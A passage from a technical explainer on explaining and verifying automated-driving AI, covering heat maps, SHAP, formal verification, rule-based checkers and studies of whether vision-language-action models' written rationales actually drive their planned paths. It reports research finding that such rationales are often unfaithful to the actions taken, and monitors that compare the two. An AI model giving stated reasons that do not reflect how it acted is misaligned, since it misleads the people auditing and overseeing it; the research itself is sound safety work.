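The researchers then built a program that produces similar comments from decision trees. It gives the most important cause and any others of similar weight, so at the pedestrian crossing it could mention both the woman and the van. People rated comments about stopping and moving off as clearer and more plausible than those about changing lanes. That may be because a stop often has one visible cause, such as a red light, while a lane change can depend on several vehicles and the car's route.

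These ratings help a designer choose what to put on a screen, but an authority can't use them to check whether the comments are true. The comments are post-hoc explanations, because the decision trees learned to predict a vehicle's actions from labelled video, separately from the software that drives the car.

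## How well can neural perception be explained?

Engineers can explain neural perception only in part. They can often show which areas of an image affected a network's output, and sometimes which change to the image would have changed the output. It is much harder to show why the network got a wrong answer from those areas, and some explanations are false. Researchers can prove that certain pixels guarantee a certain output, but mostly for networks and images far smaller than those in cars. Manufacturers therefore need ways to catch perception errors that they cannot explain.

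### A valid proof from a wrong distance

Take the motorway example again. The automated car travels at 30 m/s behind a car travelling at 25 m/s, and the safe distance is 56.3 m. The true gap is still 50 m, but the perception network now reports 60 m. The proof trace ends differently:

1. Fact: there is a car ahead in the same lane, 60 m away, travelling at 25 m/s.
2. Rule 1 (the formula): the safe distance is 56.3 m.
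3. There is no unsafe gap, because 60 m is not smaller than 56.3 m.
4. The car may keep going.

Every step is valid, and an auditor who replayed the decision from the recorded facts would get the same result. The signal temporal logic robustness calculated from those facts is +3.7 m, which looks like a small but sufficient margin. The true robustness is −6.3 m, so the cars may collide if the one ahead brakes hard. Only the first line is false, and the trace contains no reason for it because the rules start from the network's output.

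A wrong distance is one kind of grounding error, and a missed pedestrian is another. The network could also make these mistakes:

- It reports the woman on the crossing as a signpost, and the planner expects her to stay where she is.
- It places the car ahead in the next lane, so the braking rule does not apply to it.
- It reports a car where there is only a shadow, and the automated car brakes for nothing.

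*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) applies the hazard analysis of ISO 26262 to the weaknesses of perception networks. It lists a lack of explainability as a hazard because engineers who can't debug a network may leave failures in it that appear only on the road. It rates this hazard C3, the worst rating for controllability, because the driver would not know that anything was wrong.

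### Heat maps

Grad-CAM is a widely used method for drawing heat maps for convolutional networks, a common type of image network. The later layers of these networks contain many small grids of numbers, where a high number means that a certain pattern is present at that place in the image. Grad-CAM weights each grid by how much the output would change if the grid's numbers rose slightly. It then adds up the weighted grids, sets negative values to zero and stretches the result over the image.

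*Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving*, a systematic review by Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues (2024), describes a good use of Grad-CAM. Yoneda and colleagues trained a network to recognise whether an image contained sun glare, then used Grad-CAM to locate the glare. Anyone can check the location by looking at the image.

The false gap is less suited to explanation by heat map. A heat map would probably highlight the car ahead, which would at least suggest that the network had not measured the distance to a bridge. But it might look almost the same if the network had correctly reported 50 m. If the car ahead is 1.8 m wide and the camera's focal length is 1,000 pixels, the car is 36 pixels wide in the image at 50 m and 30 at 60 m. The explanation has to account for a difference of about six pixels, while a single cell of the grid may cover 16 or more.

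Grad-CAM also needs an output to explain, so if the network misses the car altogether, there is no detection to explain. An engineer can use Grad-CAM to explain the "car" score at the car's location instead, but only after learning from another source that a car was there.

### SHAP rankings

SHAP divides an output among the inputs that produced it. It uses Shapley values, a formula from game theory for sharing a joint profit fairly among partners. Suppose, to keep the numbers small, that the network's estimate depends on only two things: how large the car ahead appears in the image, and how hazy the air is. SHAP compares the actual image with a baseline, here a clear day with a car 40 m ahead, and tries every combination:

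| Taken from the actual image | Estimated gap |
|---|---|
| Neither (baseline) | 40 m |
| Apparent size only | 50 m |
| Haze only | 44 m |
| Both | 60 m |

If size comes first, it adds 10 m and haze then adds 10 m. If haze comes first, it adds 4 m and size then adds 16 m. SHAP averages over the two orders, so size contributes 13 m and haze 7 m, which sum to the 20 m difference between the baseline and the actual estimate.

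SHAP ranks size first, but haze caused the error. Given the right size and no haze, the network correctly estimates 50 m. The ranking shows what moved the estimate away from the 40 m baseline, but an investigator wants to know why it differs from the true distance.

The ranking also depends on the baseline. If the engineers choose a clear day with a car 55 m ahead, the four estimates might be 55, 50, 67 and 60 m. Haze then contributes +11 m and size −6 m, so haze ranks first, even though the network and the image have not changed. An auditor who receives a SHAP ranking should therefore ask what the baseline was and why the engineers chose it.

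Real images have far more than two inputs. Dividing one into just 20 patches gives more than a million combinations, so programs usually test only a sample. Ponn and colleagues, whose work Kuznietsov and colleagues describe, used information about the scene instead of pixels. They trained a set of decision trees on this information to predict how well a camera-based detector would perform, then calculated Shapley values for the trees. The values can show engineers which conditions the detector handles poorly, but they describe the trees, which only approximate the detector. Kuznietsov and colleagues also warn that SHAP can give results inconsistent with those of other methods, and that people can often alter "important" inputs without changing the output.

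### Counterfactual images and concepts

A counterfactual image is an altered version of the original for which the network gives a different output. In the false-gap example, a program might remove the haze step by step until the estimate fell below 56.3 m. The engineer runs the altered image through the same network, which confirms that the alteration changed the output. Editing the woman out of the recording at the crossing was a manual version of this test. According to the review, Zemni and colleagues automated it for end-to-end driving networks with a program that redraws a scene with slightly changed objects.

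It can still be hard to know exactly what the alteration changed. A program that removes haze may also sharpen the edges of the car, and either change could have corrected the estimate. A successful alteration also doesn't rule out other causes, as in the example of the woman and the van.

Concept-based methods are meant to express a network's internal values in words. A network with a concept bottleneck first estimates features that people have named, such as "wheel" or "rear light", and then derives its output from those alone. An engineer can correct a feature and see whether the output changes. But somebody has to choose the concepts and label the training images with them, and estimating the distance to a car may depend on a feature that nobody thought to name.

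Keser and colleagues kept the original detector and trained a separate concept bottleneck to check it. If the two disagree, the car has a useful warning. But the concepts explain only the concept bottleneck, so they would not show why the detector was wrong.

Engineers can also look for a concept inside a finished network, but they have to suspect that concept first. For haze, they collect images with and without it, find the direction in the network's internal values that separates the two groups, and measure how the estimated distance changes along that direction. This could show that haze generally makes cars seem further away, which would help engineers repair the fault.

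Kuznietsov and colleagues selected 84 papers from a literature search in September 2023 and sorted the methods into five groups. Three of the groups together contain 12 methods for perception: seven interpretable designs, four monitors, and one simpler model that imitates a network (Ponn and colleagues' set of trees). Most of the interpretable designs give a network's internal values a meaning people can recognise. None of the 12 methods came with a user study, so there is little evidence on whether they would help an engineer or an investigator find a fault.

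### Testing whether an explanation is true

Looking at a heat map is a poor way to test it, because people tend to expect it to highlight the car ahead and find it convincing when it does. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues introduced "sanity checks", in which they replaced a network's trained weights with random numbers to erase what it had learned. A heat map that reflects what the network learned should then change completely. Grad-CAM passed this test, but maps from some other methods hardly changed, because they mostly traced the edges of objects in the image.

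*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), which tests explanations of breast scans, describes earlier tests of methods that explain a network's output with heat maps. Hooker and colleagues removed the pixels that each method rated as most important, retrained the network and measured how much worse it became. Several methods did little better than a random ranking. Other researchers made changes to images that were too small to see and obtained very different heat maps.

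The deletion test is quicker because it needs no retraining. *Soft-CAM* (2025) uses a version for medical images that divides each image into 33-by-33-pixel squares and covers them one by one, starting with those the heat map rates highest. If the network's confidence drops quickly, the map has identified areas that matter to its prediction. For the false gap, an engineer could cover the back of the car ahead and see how far the estimate moves from 60 m.

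However, a grey square is itself an unusual sight on a motorway, so the network may react to the square instead of to the missing information. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* notes that results depend on the size of the covered areas and what replaces them. Two laboratories could therefore disagree about whether the same heat map is faithful.

There is also reason to be careful with good scores, because heat maps may be less faithful where the network performs poorly. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026) tested Grad-CAM on networks that detect faked faces and images, using fakes from 20 generators. The better a detector recognised a generator's fakes, the more faithful its heat maps were (correlation 0.94). Where the detector could not tell real from fake, the highlighted areas had no measurable relation to the areas that affected its output.

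Detecting fakes is a different task from measuring distances on a road, so the figure may not apply to driving. If the pattern does, heat maps will be least reliable in the cases that accident investigators care about. *Soft-CAM* ran its deletion test only on images that the network had classified correctly. A carmaker that did the same might get excellent scores without learning anything about how reliable heat maps are when the network makes a mistake, for example in haze.

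Faithfulness tests can also address the wrong question. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) distinguishes "Why husky?" from "Why husky and not Shih Tzu?", and finds that existing measures mostly test answers to the first. An investigator of the false gap needs an answer to the second kind of question, namely why the estimate was 60 m and not 50 m. A saliency map can correctly identify everything that contributed to the estimate without singling out what made it 10 m too long. Driving models that explain their decisions in words need similar tests.

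### Applying logic to the network itself

Ignatiev, Marques-Silva and other researchers have tried to explain neural networks with the same certainty as a proof trace, using abductive explanations. An abductive explanation is a set of input values that guarantees the network's output, whatever permitted values the other inputs take.

Suppose the estimated gap is 60 m and the output to guarantee is "the gap is at least 56.3 m", which leaves a margin of 3.7 m. The image has three patches, and the brightness of each can change slightly. At worst, these changes lower the estimate by 3 m in patch A, 2 m in patch B and 1 m in patch C. Suppose also that these effects simply add up.

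| Patches kept fixed | Lowest possible estimate | Guarantees the output? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 57 m | Yes |
| B and C | 57 m | Yes |
| B | 56 m | No |
| C | 55 m | No |

B and C together form a minimal explanation, because the guarantee fails if either is left out. A is a minimum explanation, because no smaller set would work. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) uses these definitions. The distinction matters to an auditor because a manufacturer could truthfully present B and C as the explanation without mentioning that A alone would have been enough.

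The example also shows why the calculation takes so long. A and C can each vary alone without changing the output, but not together, so a program can't test every pixel separately and combine the results. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) notes that the underlying questions are NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. It proposes starting with a smaller, simplified network whose explanations also hold for the original, then gradually adding detail to shorten the explanations.

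VeriX+, an established program, uses an exact solver to check whether groups of pixels can vary without changing the output. FAME instead calculates an upper limit for each pixel's effect, like the 3, 2 and 1 m above, and lets many pixels vary at once as long as their total effect stays within the margin. On one traffic-sign recognition network, FAME took 7.4 seconds for an average explanation of 322 pixels, compared with 185 seconds and 338 pixels for VeriX+. On another traffic-sign network, FAME was again much faster, but its explanations were longer. Boumazouza and colleagues also produced what they believe are the first formal explanations for a small ResNet, a type of network that many image systems use. This one classifies photographs of 32 by 32 pixels.

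Few people could make sense of a list of 322 pixels. *EXP-CAM* (2025) found that abductive explanations of handwritten digits typically cover large connected areas. Its method keeps only 1–2% of the pixels while preserving the network's answer and confidence. However, it finds those pixels by optimisation and doesn't prove, as an abductive explanation does, that the other pixels can't change the answer.

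The guarantee is also narrow. For the traffic signs, it covered brightness changes of up to 1% of the full range, which doesn't account for rain or a low sun. The proof also holds whether or not the network's output is right, so for the false gap, an abductive explanation would identify pixels that guarantee a wrong answer. Finding most of them in the hazy background would give the engineer a valuable clue, but finding them on the car would only confirm with certainty what the heat map had already suggested.

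### How large a network can be verified?

Formally verifying a network means proving that a property holds for every input in a given range. For example, the property might be that the estimated gap stays within 2 m of the true gap for any brightness change of up to 1%. A verification program works through the network layer by layer, calculating the lowest and highest values each part can produce. If the worst possible output is acceptable, the property holds.

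These ranges are often too wide. If a network subtracts a brightness value from itself, the answer is always 0, but a program that uses only the fact that the brightness lies between 0 and 1 may calculate a range from −1 to 1. Splitting the problem into brightness below and above 0.5 narrows the range to between −0.5 and 0.5. Leading programs keep splitting until they prove the property, find an input that breaks it (a counterexample) or run out of time. For a large network, the number of pieces can become enormous.

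Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how 13 programs performed on the same problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main part. These are its results on three sets of image problems:

| Task | Weights in the network | Image size in pixels | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
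|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify photographs | 138 million | 224 × 224 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Estimate the distance to a vehicle ahead | 0.5 to 68 million | 32 × 32 or 64 × 64 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Recognise traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 30 × 30 to 64 × 64 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The photograph classifier was the largest network, as it had been in the competition described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). Some of its 18 properties allow only one pixel to change, while others allow every pixel to change. The number of weights is a poor guide to difficulty. The traffic-sign networks were about a hundred times smaller, and the best of them recognised 96% of German signs correctly, but nobody could prove any of their properties.

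The distance problems are most like the false gap. One network generates a picture of a vehicle at a chosen distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The property requires the estimate to stay close to the chosen distance when the scene varies slightly. In 12 of the 21 cases, α,β-CROWN found a picture where the estimate was too far off. An engineer can study such a picture and perhaps add similar ones to the training data. The eight proofs are less useful because they cover only scenes the first network can generate, and real haze may look different.

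A car's perception system may work from much larger images. An 8-megapixel camera, which many newer cars have, produces 24 million colour values per image, about 160 times as many as the photograph classifier receives, although detectors often shrink or crop the image first. The largest images in the competition, in a set of six problems from Collins Aerospace, had 1.2 million values. According to the scores, α,β-CROWN solved at least one of these problems, but solving a problem can mean finding a counterexample instead of a proof.

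The competition also includes a version of YOLO, a well-known family of object detectors. To make verification feasible, its designers replaced most of the network with a much smaller one and reduced the images to 52 by 52 pixels. The original typically takes images of 416 by 416 pixels, which have 64 times as many pixels. Shrinking a picture from 1,920 pixels wide to 52 would reduce a car 36 pixels wide to about one pixel.

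*A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025) tested verification on real dashcam video. One small network detected objects and another chose an action, each with more than 96% accuracy. The test checked whether slight changes to the image could make the networks break safety and common-sense rules that they had obeyed before the change. For the five sizes of change tested, the share of cases that passed was 96.82%, 92.68%, 82.64%, 6.21% and 0%. Calling a network "verified" therefore means little without giving the size of the permitted change.

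Engineers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. Two of the competition's networks, trained in this way, classified 84% and 85% of a standard set of small photographs correctly, while ordinary networks exceed 95%. A carmaker would have to accept more errors in normal driving to get proofs about small disturbances, and few approval authorities would welcome that trade-off.

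A reported proof still needs checking, because eight of the 13 programs gave at least one wrong result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once. A claim that no counterexample exists is much harder to check than a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network on it. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring the programs to produce checkable proofs as a longer-term goal. An auditor has to trust the program for most results about networks, but not for the Isabelle proof of the safe-distance checker.

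### Catching errors without explaining them

Manufacturers can make the false gap less dangerous without knowing what caused it, for example by having the perception system output an uncertainty with each distance estimate. If the network estimates 60 m with a standard deviation of 4 m, and the planner subtracts two standard deviations, it uses 52 m. This is below the safe distance, so the car brakes. Engineers can estimate the uncertainty by training several networks separately and measuring how much their outputs differ.

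This works only if the network reports high uncertainty when its estimate is wrong. If it reported a standard deviation of 1 m, the planner would use 58 m and the car would keep going. Pavlitska and colleagues note that networks can assign high confidence even to physically impossible results, such as pedestrians floating in the air. Engineers therefore have to compare the reported uncertainty with measured errors, including those in haze. They can't just subtract a very large amount, because the car would then brake even when the gap is safe.

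A second kind of sensor helps because it may fail for different reasons. Radar calculates distance from the time an echo takes to return, so haze that causes errors in a camera network's estimate should hardly affect the radar's. If the camera network estimates 60 m and the radar measures 50 m, the planner can use the shorter distance and log the discrepancy.

The benefit depends on how independent the two sensors are. Suppose each misses one car in 1,000. If their failures are unrelated, both miss the same car one time in a million. If the radar also misses one in ten of the cars that the camera misses, perhaps because heavy rain affects both, then both miss one car in 10,000. That is a hundred times as many, although each sensor's own miss rate is unchanged. A manufacturer that relies on redundancy needs evidence about joint failures, which are rare and therefore hard to measure.

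Monitors for unfamiliar input, which can check the network's internal values as well as the image, might flag dense haze as unusual and make the car slow down. However, the network can also make a wrong estimate from an image that looks ordinary. Kuznietsov and colleagues describe a method by Hacker and colleagues that monitors the heat map instead. The program stores a typical heat map for each kind of traffic sign and raises an alarm if the current one differs too much. This can work even if the map is a poor explanation, as long as it looks different when the network makes a mistake.

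A plausibility rule, like the one for misread speed limits, can also catch some errors. At a closing speed of 5 m/s, the gap should shrink by half a metre in a tenth of a second. If the estimate instead jumps from 50 m to 60 m, the car ahead would have to be pulling away at 100 m/s, so the rule can reject the new value. The rule would not help if haze had lengthened every estimate for the past minute, because there would be no jump. The radar could still reveal the error, and a trace that recorded "camera 60 m, radar 50 m, used 50 m" would show an investigator which sensor's estimate was wrong, though not why.

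## Does a rule explain the decision if a neural network made it?

A rule explains a driving decision only if the rule chose the action. If a neural network proposes actions and a rule can reject them, the rule explains the rejections but not why the network proposed what it did. If a program describes the network's action in logic afterwards, the description can be accurate without giving the network's reason. Recent systems combine networks and rules in all these ways, so an auditor has to establish what the rules do while the car is driving. Some driving models write their reasons in English, but these may not explain the decision either. In tests from 2026, the written reasons often had little influence on the planned path.

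### Choosing, checking and describing

On the motorway, the automated car brakes when it is 50 m behind a slower car and the safe distance is 56.3 m. Cars that work very differently could all produce the same proof trace, ending in "the gap is unsafe, so brake".

If a logic program drives the car, its trace gives the actual reason for the decision, because the car would have kept going if the gap had been 60 m.

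Suppose a neural network proposes a path ten times a second, and a checker tests each proposal against the same rule. If the network proposes to keep going when the gap is unsafe, the checker rejects the proposal and brakes, and the trace explains the braking. But the network may propose braking itself, perhaps because it misclassified a shadow as an obstacle, and then the checker has nothing to reject. The checker can still derive that the gap was unsafe, but the car would have braked without the rule.

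A network can also drive alone while a separate program, such as Rizaldi and colleagues' monitor, compares its movements with the rules afterwards.

| What the logic does | What its trace explains | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the action | The action | Why perception supplied those facts |
| Checks a network's proposal | Each rejection and the fallback that follows | Why the network made the proposal |
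| Describes an action afterwards | Whether the action obeyed the rules | Why the car did it |

The more options the rules reject, the more they determine the decision rather than only check it. If a network proposes six paths and the rules reject five, the trace fully explains why the car took the sixth. If the rules reject only one, the network's ranking determines which of the other five the car takes.

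### Splitting a safety requirement between a network and a checker

Manufacturers have a practical reason to add a checker. ISO 26262 is poorly suited to neural networks, and developing a large one to ASIL D would be very hard. Part 9 of the standard allows ASIL decomposition, in which engineers split a safety requirement between two independent elements. An ASIL D requirement can become a C and an A, two Bs, or a D and a QM (ordinary quality management). With the last split, the checker must be developed to ASIL D, but the network only to QM.

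Each element must be able to meet the original requirement by itself. Engineers must analyse whether one event could disable both elements, and whether a failure in one could spread to the other. Two copies of the same software generally do not count as independent, because they contain the same mistakes. Engineers must also still integrate and test the combined system at the original grade.

For the motorway, a design could work like this:

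1. The network plans a path for the next few seconds from camera images.
2. The checker gets the positions and speeds of nearby objects from radar.
3. For each moment of the planned path, the checker compares the gap ahead with the safe distance.
4. If every gap is large enough, the path goes to the steering and brakes.
5. Otherwise, the checker discards the path and orders a fallback, such as braking at 6 m/s² in the current lane.

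The checker can be far simpler than the network because detecting a bad path is easier than finding a good one. Engineers can write exact requirements for the checker, test it thoroughly and perhaps prove parts of it correct.

The design fails if the checker relies on the network's own perception. If haze makes the camera network estimate a distance of 60 m instead of 50 m, a checker that reads the same list of objects also uses 60 m and approves the path. It misses every car that the network misses, so it cannot meet the requirement alone, however carefully engineers wrote its code.

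Separate sensors help, but the two elements may still share a computer, a power supply, a map or an estimate of the car's position. If the checker also uses a neural network, the two networks may have been trained on the same recordings and may both fail on the same unusual pedestrian.

Independence is also easier for some rules than others. Radar can measure the distance to a car without identifying it, which is enough for a rule against collisions, but it cannot read the colour of a traffic light. A checker for red lights would probably need a second camera and a second network, or a signal from the traffic light itself. A manufacturer can therefore make a much better case for decomposition when the requirement is to avoid collisions than when it is to obey traffic law.

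### What the checker's log would contain

If the radar measured the true gap, the log of a rejection might read:

- Proposal: stay in lane at 30 m/s (full path stored).
- Camera network: car ahead at 60 m.
- Radar: car ahead at 50 m, travelling at 25 m/s.
- Rule: safe distance, with the version and fingerprint of the rule file.
- Result: 56.3 m needed, 50 m available, proposal rejected.
- Action: fallback braking at 6 m/s², with the time it began.

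This record explains the braking completely, apart from any error in the radar. The camera's estimate of the gap, which was 10 m too long, is also a clue to why the network would have kept going. But a network that turns images directly into a path may never estimate the gap, and its record would then lack that clue.

The log should also include approved proposals, with the margin by which each passed. They are needed to calculate what share of proposals the checker rejects, and a rise in that share would be a useful warning that the network has got worse. The EU recorder is too small to hold them all, because at ten checks a second its recommended 2,500 timestamps would last just over four minutes. The recorder could store the rejections, and the manufacturer's own log could store the approvals.

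An investigator should not treat a rule checker's approval as the reason for a neural network's decision. For example, the checker might log that braking for a woman at a crossing was permitted, when the network had braked only in response to a van.

### Rules that work only during training

Engineers can also use rules to train a network. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules* (Dagda, Asodia and colleagues, 2026) describes training a vision-language-action model (VLA) with three checks from the UK Highway Code, on safe speed, following distance and giving way to vulnerable road users. A VLA is a neural network that takes in images and text and outputs driving actions, often with a written rationale.

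The VLA first learns to imitate a rule-based driver in the CARLA simulator. For each scene, the researchers sample four slightly different actions and calculate where each would take the car a moment later. A second network, a vision-language model that they leave unchanged, supplies predicates such as "the road is wet". A logic program uses these to select the checks that apply and scores each action +1 for passing a check or −1 for failing it. Training makes the higher-scoring actions more likely, with a penalty for departing from the original driver's actions.

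On about 3,600 test images, the best version passed 97.6% of the checks, up from 92.9% before training with the rules. The largest change was in giving way, a check the VLA failed in every applicable scene after imitation alone and in none after training with the rules. On icy roads, compliance with the speed check rose from 43.6% to 100%. The score for following distance hardly improved, rising from 0.75 to 0.80 on a scale from −1 to +1.

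The rules are used in training, not while the car drives. If this VLA stops for a pedestrian, there is no proof trace for the stop, and an engineer can explain only that training rewarded braking in similar scenes. Even the link between one rule and one behaviour is uncertain. When Dagda and colleagues left the giving-way check out of the training, giving-way violations rose from 0% to 6.1%. But leaving out the speed check also raised them to 5.4%, and leaving out the distance check to 4.4%.

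The scores also depend on the vision-language model, which supplies the predicates for both training and testing. If it overlooks a pedestrian, the giving-way check does not apply, so the VLA loses no reward in training and the test records no violation.

### Rules that influence the path without fixing it

*A Neuro-Symbolic Framework Combining Inductive and Deductive Reasoning for Autonomous Driving Planning* (Wei and AbdAlmageed, 2026) describes a planner that applies its rules while the car is driving. A perception network reports objects as predicates. From these, a language model generates three to six suggestions for the scene, each with an action, a target speed and a type. An answer set program combines the suggestions with fixed safety rules and settles conflicts by type, putting emergencies first, then precautions, then legal compliance and efficiency. The output is one of nine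 actions, such as "yield" or "change lane left", with one of six target speeds.

This decision then enters a neural network as a list of numbers. The list shifts the network's plan and adjusts the starting speed in a simple model of how a car moves. Finally, the network adds a limited correction to the resulting path.

A proof trace can therefore explain why the program decided on "yield", but it can't fully explain the path, because the design doesn't guarantee that the path follows the decision. To measure how much the decision controls the path, an engineer could replace "yield" with "keep lane" in the same scene and see how the path changes. Wei and AbdAlmageed compare the planner with and without the rules, which shows that the rules matter on average, but they don't report this test.

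The language model writes new suggestions as the car drives, so an authority cannot approve a fixed rule file in advance. The model also labels each suggestion as an emergency or something less urgent, and the label determines which suggestion takes priority. If the manufacturer stored every suggestion, an auditor could replay the logic exactly, but the replay would start from labels that nobody has proved correct.

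The language model's speed is a further limit because it takes about a second to run, compared with about 2.5 milliseconds for the logic. In their driving simulation, Wei and AbdAlmageed refreshed the model's suggestions every 1.5 seconds and ran the logic ten times a second on the latest set. A car at 30 m/s travels 45 m between refreshes.

### Reasons written by the driving model

A VLA's rationale looks more like an ordinary explanation than any of these traces do. One from NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 reads, "Slow down for the red traffic light ahead since it is red." The same model plans the car's path, so a reader could easily assume that the sentence gives the reason for that path.

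The structure of these models does not guarantee that the planned path depends on the text they produce. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of driving models that reason before they act, points out that some models produce the text and the path from the same visual features, without using the text to determine the path. In the Alpamayo models, the part that plans the path receives the text, but it also receives information from the cameras and could plan the path without using the text.

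Some evidence favours rationales. In *Lost in Fog* (2026), Priyadershi and Frtunikj, who work at NVIDIA, tested an earlier model, Alpamayo R1, on 1,996 recorded scenes. They added noise, fog, darkness or glare to the images and compared the results with those from the clean images. The path moved by 4.1 m on average when the rationale stayed the same and by 21.8 m when it changed. Under the paper's formula, these distances combine the differences at all 64 points of the path, so 21.8 m is roughly 2.7 m per point.

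In a second test, Priyadershi and Frtunikj stopped the model from writing a rationale. Its average error was 11.8% lower when it could write one, and lane changes benefited most. But writing also gives a model more computation before it plans, so the improvement does not show that the rationale's content mattered. They acknowledge this limit and call the link between changed rationales and changed paths a correlation. Fog could cause errors in the rationale and the path separately, because both start from the same images.

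In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) distinguish functional reasoning from faithful reasoning. Reasoning is functional if it improves the driving, even if it isn't faithful. The researchers compared Alpamayo models before and after a round of reward-based training, using 200 scenes and a human annotator. The planned paths often improved even when the rationale stayed the same or got worse.

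### What happens when someone changes the rationale

A more direct test is to edit the sentence and leave the images unchanged. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, did this with four VLAs. For example, they changed "Nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side" to a nudge right for a truck on the left. Any new wording might change the path slightly, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase, then compared the remainder with the effect of blanking out the cameras.

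Changing the meaning of the text had only 14% to 19% as much effect on Alpamayo 1.5 as blanking the cameras. Two other models, AutoVLA and ORION, reacted more when the researchers deleted the text or replaced it with meaningless filler than when they changed its meaning.

*VLADriveBench* (2026) reports a similar contrast. ORION's rationales matched its actions well but did not cause them, while Alpamayo 1.5's matched less well but did have a causal effect. An auditor who checked only whether rationales and actions agree would have wrongly preferred ORION.

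Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) report an exception in *CausalDriveBench*. They gave Alpamayo 1.5 contradictory rationales for one scene, and its path did not change. One scene can't overturn the other results, but their average effect is modest, so the rationale may have no effect in many scenes. Across 13 models, Chembu and colleagues also found almost no correlation between answering questions about causes correctly and planning accurate paths, although 13 models are too few to rule out a moderate link.

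Manalu and colleagues also checked whether each model went the way its rationale indicated. AutoVLA did so in 187 of 202 scenes in one set of recordings, but Alpamayo 1.5 did so in only 71 of 155, about what a coin toss would give. The measurement may exaggerate the problem because it uses the side on which the path ends. On a road that bends right, a car can move left within its lane and still end up to the right of its original heading. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) describes such a case, in which a path that correctly nudged left around a bin ended 6.58 m to the right.

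A car can be safer when its path ignores its rationale. Yu and colleagues examined 150 rationales from Alpamayo 1.5 and judged a third of them unreliable, mostly because they described something that was not there. In one, the plan was to overtake on the left while a car was approaching in the opposite lane. If the path always matched the rationale, the rationale would be a faithful explanation, but the car might have hit the oncoming vehicle. Making rationales more faithful is therefore safe only if they also become more accurate. Foutter and colleagues trained a model for both, using a second model that checks each step of the reasoning against the scene and the action. This method improved their faithfulness score by 4% over the best existing training method. They acknowledge that a model could pass all these checks and still produce its action through a process other than the stated reasoning.

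### Using a rationale as a check

A rationale can be useful even if it did not cause the action. Yu and colleagues treat the rationale as a temporary rule and test whether the planned path does what it describes. Of the 100 reliable rationales, 26 did not match the path. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched.

Their best automatic monitor gives a language model the rationale, the path and the path's position relative to the lanes on a detailed map. It caught 21 of the 26 mismatches between path and rationale and raised four false alarms. It was less precise as a safety alarm, flagging seven of the nine unsafe paths but also 18 of the 91 safe ones. The other two unsafe paths matched their rationales, so the monitor could not be expected to catch them.

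Priyadershi and Frtunikj propose a different alarm, which goes off when the rationale changes. With slight noise in the images, it caught 78.7% of large changes in the path and gave a false alarm in 4.1% of the other cases. With heavy noise, the figures were 63.3% and 27.1%. For comparison, the method needs a clean copy of each image, which a car in fog does not have. They suggest comparing rationales from successive moments instead, but have not tested this.

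Neither alarm could serve as the independent element in an ASIL decomposition. The rationale comes from the same model and cameras as the path, so both can fail to account for the same pedestrian, and the two will then agree.

### Do rules make the car drive worse?

A rule layer could make a car slow and jerky by rejecting reasonable actions. Yu and colleagues tested a simple proximity rule that raises an alarm if another road user is within the area the car could reach in two seconds. It flagged 33 of the 91 safe paths and only four of the nine unsafe ones. If the rule could have vetoed paths, it would have interrupted those 33 safe ones, and each unnecessary stop could cause a rear-end collision.

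Dagda and colleagues' best version also drove more cautiously than the two others they trained with the same rules. It braked in 38.7% of cases on straight roads, compared with about 30% for the others, and accelerated in 4%, compared with about 10%. This caution may be appropriate near pedestrians, but the test used recorded images, so it does not show how much longer a journey would take.

Wei and AbdAlmageed provide a fuller comparison with MomAD, an existing neural planner that theirs extends. The first four rows come from simulated drives and the last two from recorded ones:

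| Measure | MomAD | With rules and vehicle model |
|---|---|---|
| Driving score (higher is better) | 47.91 | 50.24 |
| Successful routes | 18.11% | 21.82% |
| Efficiency (higher is better) | 174.91 | 179.73 |
| Comfort (higher is better) | 51.20 | 49.51 |
| Collision rate, average over 3 seconds | 0.09% | 0.07% |
| Collision rate at 1 second | 0.01% | 0.03% |

The new planner made better progress but was slightly less comfortable, which Wei and AbdAlmageed attribute to abrupt switches between decisions. Not all of the improvement comes from the rules, because Wei and AbdAlmageed also added the model of how a car moves. In a separate test with the rules alone, the planned paths were closer to those of human drivers, but the average collision rate rose from 0.09% to 0.11%. Both planners still failed on most routes, so the figures are better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its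 size in a commercial car.

A well-chosen rule need not be very cautious. If both cars on the motorway travel at 30 m/s, the safe-distance rule with the settings used above requires a gap of 39 m, while the two-second rule for human drivers requires 60 m. Rules can also permit a car to proceed. Cai and colleagues asked a language model whether a car in Massachusetts could pass a stopped school bus on a divided road. Without the traffic rules, the model classed this as illegal and unsafe, but when given the passage from the state handbook that permits it, the model allowed the car to continue.

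## Which methods supply the evidence a safety case needs?

No single method supplies all the evidence a safety case needs. SHAP rankings and heat maps dominate published work on driving AI, but they lack the form a hazard analysis requires. Causal models have the right form, but the one researchers tested missed four of seven causes. Proof traces work well for decisions but poorly for perception. Crash statistics can show that a fleet injures fewer people than human drivers do, but they can't show what a manufacturer has to fix after a car enters a closed lane.

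### Nineteen criteria and six methods

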